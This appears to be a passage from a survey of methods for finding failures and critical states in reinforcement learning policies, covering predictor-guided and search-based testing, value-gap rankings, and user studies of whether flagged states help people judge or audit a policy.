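A 95% chance of reaching the junction at least once requires about 300,000 runs. A better score doesn't help, and neither does choosing moments from across the whole range of scores, as Grushin and colleagues did, because both methods can only select states that the runs reached. A value gap can be computed for any state, but someone has to think of the junction first, and the network's estimate there may be highly unreliable.

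*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) argues that the rarity of dangerous events is a basic obstacle for self-driving cars, since the amount of data needed often grows dramatically as those events become rarer. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes one response, which is to remove the uneventful states from a sequence and join the rest, so that learning concentrates on them. The paper calls a state critical if the estimated chance of a crash from there is above zero, which measures danger rather than how much the choice of action matters.

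### Searching for failures

Another approach is to look directly for situations in which the policy fails. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet. After about 300,000 episodes of training, it fell only once in 110,000 episodes, so finding even one fall by random testing could take more episodes than the training had. Uesato and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, used the policy's own past instead:

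1. During training, record each starting position, how far training had progressed and whether the humanoid fell.
2. Train a network to predict a fall from this information.
3. Draw many new starting positions and run the finished policy only from the one with the highest predicted risk.
4. Repeat with new positions until the policy fails.

In the median case, predictor-guided search found a fall by the humanoid after 33 episodes, while random testing needed about 3,100 times as many. The search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours for random testing. In a driving simulator, the search found a crash after 5 episodes instead of 1,000.

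The same predictor can help estimate how often the policy fails. The tester picks risky starting positions more often than they occur in normal use and gives their results correspondingly less weight. For example, if a position is ten times as common in the test as in normal use, a fall from it counts as a tenth of a fall. Estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 15,000 episodes this way and 510,000 with random testing.

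Using failures from earlier versions of a policy depends on the assumption that those versions fail in ways related to the final one. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DreamTest* by rerunning recorded situations with the finished policy. In a parking task, more than half of the situations recorded as failures now succeeded, while 20 recorded as successes now failed. An old failure can still point to a difficult region, but it is not reliable evidence that the finished policy will fail there.

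#### Search-based testing since then

Software engineers have since developed this idea as *search-based testing*. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a testing tool, defines the aim as finding states or configurations from which the policy fails to solve its task. Many of these methods use genetic algorithms, which repeatedly alter and combine the most promising tests. *FairTest* (2026) applies search to groups of agents, where a failure is an unfair outcome instead of a crash.

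The search needs a signal to follow, and a good policy gives very little. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) point out that every successful test in CartPole brings the same reward, so the reward cannot show which tests came close to failure. Their method starts with the situations that a person expects to be hardest, such as a high initial speed, and then spreads out into untested regions, because a policy can pass a hard test and fail an easier one. For example, if a setting runs from 0 to 1 and earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the next test uses 1, the value farthest from any earlier test, and the one after that uses 0.5. The method required less than half the testing effort of random testing.

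Xu and colleagues instead train a *world model*, a network that predicts how an episode will unfold. It learns from the training records how the environment responds and how the policy acts. Given a new starting configuration, it generates several possible episodes and estimates the chance of failure, so the real simulator only has to run the cases with the highest estimates. The table gives the average number of new failures found in 50 simulator runs, excluding exact repeats of failures already in the training records.

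| Task | World model | Best predictor that sees only the configuration | Random testing or random alteration of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 14.5 | 11.2 | 0.7 |
| Keeping a humanoid upright | 21.5 | 17.6 | 4.0 |
| Driving from camera images | 12.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |

The advantage over the other predictors was statistically significant for parking and driving but not for the humanoid. Generating the episode mattered most in driving. When the researchers used the same network to score configurations without generating episodes, ranking quality fell from 0.393 to 0.177. A random ranking would score about 0.115. Ranking quality hardly changed for the humanoid, probably because its starting position largely determines whether it falls.

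Counting only new failures also made a large difference. In the driving task, a genetic search that started from known failures produced 36.8 failures per run on average, but 33.0 of them were copies of known ones. Ranking 3,000 fresh configurations found three times as many new failures, although the genetic search would have looked better on a raw count.

These three tasks are also the largest in the studies described here. The humanoid's starting position consists of 47 numbers, and the driving policy works from camera images. Training the ten world models for each task took about three to ten hours if done one after another, and a search by ranking then took 2 to 30 minutes.

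This kind of search finds a starting configuration that leads to failure, and someone still has to find the critical state in the run that decided the outcome. Replaying one failed run takes far less compute than replaying 100,000 ordinary ones. The replay should try better actions as well as random ones, because true criticality is low in states where the policy's own action is the mistake. The search also depends on how the tester defines failure. For example, a mouse that runs confidently to the wrong corner counts as a failure only if the test checks whether it reached the cheese.

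### Ranking states that no run has visited

If a search finds nothing, there may still be failures it missed. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, make this objection to search-based testing and propose a method that covers every state, including those the policy has never visited. It requires a complete model of the environment, with the probability of every transition. The importance of a state is:

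rank(s) = maxₐ e(s, a) − minₐ e(s, a)

Here e(s, a) is the highest achievable probability of staying safe after action a. If one action leaves a 99% chance of staying safe and another at most 40%, the rank is 0.59. This is a value gap, but it comes from the model of the environment instead of a learned estimate, and it assumes the safest possible behaviour afterwards. The method then works as follows:

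1. For every state, compute the probability of staying safe if all untested decisions are as good as possible, and again if they are as bad as possible.
2. Check what the policy does in the highest-ranked states and fix those decisions in the model.
3. Recompute both probabilities and the ranking, and repeat until the two probabilities nearly agree everywhere or the testing budget runs out.

If a state meets the safety requirement even in the worst case, the policy is provably safe from there, even without testing all its later decisions. The proof holds only if the model of the environment is correct, and a complete model is rarely available for a real road, let alone for a language model's conversations. For larger state spaces, Pranger and colleagues group similar states and test only some in each group, but this can miss unsafe decisions in the rest.

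## Whether flagged states help people judge a policy

Whichever method produces a list of important states, a person still has to draw the right conclusion from it. Some user studies have asked which explanation people prefer, and others have tested how well people judge or predict a policy. Very few come close to testing whether people can find a real fault.

### Three kinds of error in a policy's critical states

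Huang and colleagues compare the states that a policy treats as critical with those that a person who knows the task considers critical. The two sets can differ, and the policy may take the wrong action even in a state that belongs to both. The first two examples in this table come from their paper, and the third is invented.

| Error | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False negative | The person considers the state critical, but the policy does not | The car doesn't treat stopping at a red light as critical |
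| False positive | The policy treats the state as critical, but the person does not | The car treats slowing down as critical although the next car is far ahead |
| Wrong action | Both treat the state as critical, but the policy acts wrongly | The car speeds up when a pedestrian is on a crosswalk |

Any of these errors is a reason not to use the policy. If the person uses it under supervision, the list also helps them know when to take control, as it did for the passenger who planned to watch for pedestrians away from crosswalks.

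### The Pong and driving studies

Huang and colleagues made short lists of Pong states by hand, with at most one error in each, to see how people react to each error. They divided 72 people into six groups. Five groups each saw a different list: a correct one, one with a false negative, one with a wrong action, and two with false positives of different severity. They told the sixth group only that the policy wins 95% of the time. Everyone then rated the policy and said whether they would take control in each of six test states, two of which were critical.

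People who saw a wrong action trusted the policy less than those who saw the correct list, were less willing to use it and thought it needed more help (p < 0.0001 for each). False negatives and false positives had no significant effect on these ratings. People who saw lists with these errors took control somewhat more often in the critical test states, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Huang and colleagues suggest that people give a policy the benefit of the doubt in a game as simple as Pong. With about 12 people per group, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

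Even a correct list didn't make people fully trust the policy. Almost half of those who saw one still took control in a critical state, although they had seen the policy act correctly in similar states.

The second study used two driving policies, one trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. The first crashed once every 700 steps on average and the second once every 640, so crash rates would hardly have distinguished them. But the second failed in a few simple traffic situations that the first could handle. Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps of each policy, took the 10% of states with the largest value gaps, grouped them into ten clusters and picked the most critical state from each. Of the 60 participants, 20 saw these states, 20 saw randomly chosen states and 20 watched each policy drive for a minute.

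Only the people who saw critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). They also tended to rate the better policy higher on trust, but those differences were not significant. They agreed significantly more with the better policy's choice of critical states.

This is evidence from a single pair of policies that critical states improved people's judgement. But the people who saw critical states were also less likely than the other groups to take control from either policy. That extra trust is welcome for the better policy but may be misplaced for the worse one, because the test states included two situations it had not learned to handle.

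### Telling policies apart

Several later studies asked people to compare policies. Amir and Amir found that people did this better with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with random ones, and Huber, Weitz and colleagues found the same. Amir and Amir used three Pac-Man policies trained for different lengths of time, and their participants also rated the HIGHLIGHTS clips as more helpful.

HIGHLIGHTS works less well when all the policies are reasonably good. Amitai and Amir trained three policies for Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river. The policies scored 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 on average. The 74 participants saw either HIGHLIGHTS clips of each policy or clips of situations in which two policies disagreed, then picked the better policy in each pair. Those who saw disagreements did significantly better on all three pairs. Many of those who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips thought the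 best policy was indecisive, apparently because a single clip showed its frog hopping back and forth between logs.

In a second study, 45 people judged which of two driving policies prioritized a given aim more, such as speed or keeping its distance. Disagreement clips led to significantly more correct answers than HIGHLIGHTS clips for one pair of policies, but largely because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. On another question, disagreement clips led to fewer correct answers, though not significantly, because one car happened to have an empty lane in the clips and so did not seem to prioritize distance. With only five clips per summary, one unrepresentative clip can mislead people whichever method selects it. Participants had no clear preference between the two kinds of summary.

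*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes two studies of how well people can identify a policy's priorities. Participants saw states chosen either by value gap or by how often they occurred, with or without bars that split the action values by type of reward. The reward bars helped in both studies. Choosing states by value gap helped in the Pac-Man study (159 people, p = 0.002) but not in the driving study (127 people).

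Even with both kinds of help, people often misjudged a policy's priorities when they were close. One driving policy had received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People could answer that it preferred one, preferred the other or was indifferent. About 55% answered correctly with value-gap states and bars, 44% with frequent states and bars, 26% with value-gap states alone and 18% with frequent states alone. Although people did better with the bars, they were not more satisfied with the explanation, so satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute for testing understanding.

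### What people prefer

The user survey for StateMask measured only preference. Cheng and colleagues showed 41 people videos of the simulated penalty shootout, highlighting the steps that StateMask and three other methods marked as important, and asked which explanation best matched their intuition. For a nearly optimal policy, 71% chose StateMask, and for a weaker one, 59% did. Cheng and colleagues conclude that StateMask helps people understand a policy better, but participants did not have to predict the policy's behaviour or find a mistake.

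Matching a viewer's intuition is also a doubtful goal when checking a policy. If a policy has learned to treat an empty crosswalk as critical, an accurate explanation should look odd. A method that flagged only sensible states would probably score well in a survey of viewers' intuitions and hide the policy's mistake.

Admoni and colleagues measured both preference and performance. Their method, SySLLM, describes 50 runs of a policy in words and has a language model summarise the descriptions. The user study used three policies for a game in which the player finds a key and unlocks a door: an efficient one, one that could see only a three-by-three area, and one that acted at random. Of the 192 people in the analysis, 75.5% preferred the written summary to HIGHLIGHTS clips for understanding the policy's overall behaviour.

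However, text and clips did not differ significantly when people had to match a summary to one of three videos. For the short-sighted policy, people who read the text were significantly more confident (p = 0.0008) but not significantly more accurate. That extra confidence could be a problem in a safety check.

Experts in reinforcement learning watched videos of the policies and confirmed about 82% of the points in the summaries, counting partial matches as half. No expert agreed with the statement that one policy frequently checks for walls. Some participants liked the summaries because they explained why the policy acted as it did. But the language model had seen only records of the policy's observations, actions and rewards, so any reasons it gave were guesses.

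### Predicting what a policy will do

*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people understood policies under attack. The policies had to steer to a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker replaced some of their actions with harmful ones. The xSRL method draws a graph whose nodes are groups of similar states and whose arrows are actions. It labels each node with estimates of future reward and the risk of breaking a safety rule.

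The study had 270 participants in nine groups of 30. Each group saw one of three kinds of explanation for both an unprotected policy and one of three protected policies. Participants were asked what the policy would do in a high-risk state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. They were also asked which of the two policies was safer. The last column averages the three groups that saw each kind of explanation.

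| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected policy | Correct answers, protected policies | Chose the safer policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-risk states with both estimates | 48.1% | 68.9% | 70.0% |
| Graph alone | 60.4% | 73.7% | 84.4% |
| Graph with both estimates | 60.4% | 77.4% | 81.1% |

The first row, which is the closest to a list of flagged states, has the lowest figures throughout. People seem to learn less from a few dangerous moments than from an overview that includes what comes before and after them. Adding the estimates to the graph made little difference, and participants were slightly better at choosing the safer policy with the plain graph. Participants had also watched videos in which the unprotected policy failed and the protected one succeeded, so they could have picked the safer policy without any explanation.

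In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could predict what a policy would do in unfamiliar situations. They trained a policy to reach a goal in a grid of four connected rooms, always starting from the same room. It usually succeeded from there but usually failed from one of the other rooms. Participants watched ten runs from the training room and then saw the policy start in that other room. They had to pick its real behaviour from three videos. One false video showed a success and the other a different kind of failure.

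| Runs people had watched | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Random runs | 4.0% |
| Runs containing the states with the lowest policy entropy | 14.6% |
| Runs that began from states all over the grid | 36.4% |

The first two groups did worse than random guessing, which would have been right 33.3% of the time. They had repeatedly watched the policy succeed and probably expected it to succeed in the new room too. Critical states didn't correct this expectation because none of the runs entered the room where the policy failed.

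Frost and colleagues produced the runs in the last row by using a second policy to steer the first to unfamiliar but reachable places, then letting the first continue on its own. This method did significantly better than the others, but people still did barely better than chance. The study had only ten people per group. In a second task, where people predicted only success or failure, accuracy ranged from 63% to 69%, with no significant differences.

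### Dangers the policy has not learned

In Frost and colleagues' experiment, the fault didn't show up in the list because the policy never reached the relevant states. Collecting more varied states helps with that. The problem is harder when the data includes a dangerous state but the policy hasn't learned that it is dangerous, because the value gap computed from the policy's own estimates may then be small.

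Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road, and the car can brake or drive on. The true action values are 1 for braking and −10 for driving on, so the gap between the best action and the average is 5.5. Here are two policies that both drive on:

| Policy | Estimated value of braking | Estimated value of driving on | Best minus average | Flagged at a threshold of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has not learned that pedestrians matter | 0.9 | 1 | 0.05 | No |
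| Has learned that braking here is bad | −4 | 1 | 2.5 | Yes |

The second policy's mistake appears on the list as a wrong action, a kind of error people noticed easily in the Pong study. The first policy's mistake is a false negative, a kind they hardly noticed. The list is therefore better at revealing where a policy strongly prefers the wrong action than where it hasn't learned what to do, even though either mistake would make the car hit the pedestrian.

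A person can spot a false negative only by noticing that a state is missing, but a state can be missing for harmless reasons. In their driving study, Huang and colleagues showed people ten of about 1,000 flagged states for each policy. A missing situation might have been among the flagged states that weren't shown, fallen just below the cut-off, or never come up in the recorded steps. They acknowledge that people must know the task well and infer from a few examples what else the policy treats as critical.

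An auditor could reduce this burden by writing down situations that ought to be critical before seeing the policy's list, then checking the policy's action and value gap in each. A value gap of zero at a red light shows that the policy doesn't treat that state as critical, whereas a red light's absence from a list of ten might only mean that ten other states had larger gaps. This method requires a way to create the situations, and it can't reveal a danger that the auditor hasn't thought of.

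A value gap can still give useful warnings about a policy that has learned most of its task. For one Beamrider policy, it gave a warning before almost half of the losses.

#### Good performance with odd critical states

Huang and colleagues leave open what to conclude when a policy performs very well but its critical states make no sense. They suspect that people should not trust it, because it probably hasn't understood the task and will fail in situations unlike its training. The mouse that learned to run to the corner shows how a policy can score perfectly in training for the wrong reason. The driving study also fits their suspicion. The less-trained policy crashed only slightly more often than the other, but its critical states included false positives and it failed in some simple situations.

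One pair of policies can't settle the question, and an odd list may have other causes. The value estimates may be wrong for actions that the policy never takes, which would make the list look strange even though the policy behaves well. The person may also be mistaken. In a game of Connect 4, StateMask marked the policy's first move as important. Cheng and colleagues point out that starting in the centre column usually gives an advantage, but a beginner who didn't know this might call the result a false positive.

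Replaying the state with other actions can help separate these cases. If the return hardly changes, the value estimates are probably wrong. If it falls sharply, the choice matters for this policy, and the person should find out why. But even a list full of estimation errors doesn't show that the policy will fail elsewhere. None of these studies tested the hunch directly, which researchers could do by training many policies to the same level of performance, having people rate how sensible their critical states look, and checking whether the ratings predict failures in new environments.

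### Looking for a planted flaw

The most direct test of flagged states would be to build a fault into a policy and see whether people can find it. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, came closest. They trained three Frogger policies, one of which received a penalty of 10,000 for falling into the river instead of the usual 200. Since reaching the far bank earned only 5,000, this policy learned never to jump towards the logs. In 2,000 test games it never drowned or got across, and it lost all its lives to cars or the time limit.

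The researchers made 11 kinds of video summary. Some showed states with especially high or low values, some showed states where the policy's choice of action was especially certain or uncertain, and others showed common or rare states or a mixture. The analysis included 77 people, who believed they were watching human players. Each person saw six of the 11 kinds and marked the parts of the game where each player needed more practice.

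With several kinds of summary, people judged fairly accurately how the three policies compared in skill. But their answers suggested that the policy with the river penalty needed practice everywhere, when its main problem was jumping onto the logs. Sequeira and Gervasio think its behaviour was too limited for any of the summaries to show the difference.

Their accuracy scores for this question are misleading, however, because they used the number of deaths in each part of the game to measure where a player needed practice. This policy avoided the river and so never died there, which means a viewer who correctly named the river would have counted as wrong. The distribution of answers is better evidence than the scores. The example also shows how a record of failures can point to the wrong place, since the frog was killed by cars but stayed beside the road because the policy avoided water.

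None of the other studies tested whether a selection of states helps people find a flaw in a trained policy. Huang and colleagues planted errors in their Pong lists, but the lists were short and made by hand, not produced by a policy. Shefin and colleagues used their own graph to choose where to attack a policy and then protected the policy, but their participants watched the resulting failure instead of searching for its cause. Greydanus and colleagues planted a cue in the policy's input, but they tested saliency maps, not a selection of states.

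None of these studies asked auditors to use states flagged by value gap or replay to find a planted flaw in a trained policy, and none gave auditors flagged steps from a language model's transcript. Such transcripts are hard to check by hand, and the experts who labelled the Who&When benchmark were unsure about many of their answers. Researchers could give one group of auditors transcripts with flagged steps, a second group the same transcripts with an equal number of steps marked at random, and a third group the same transcripts without marks. Some of the transcripts would need to come from runs without a flaw, because otherwise an auditor who suspected every flagged step would appear to do well.
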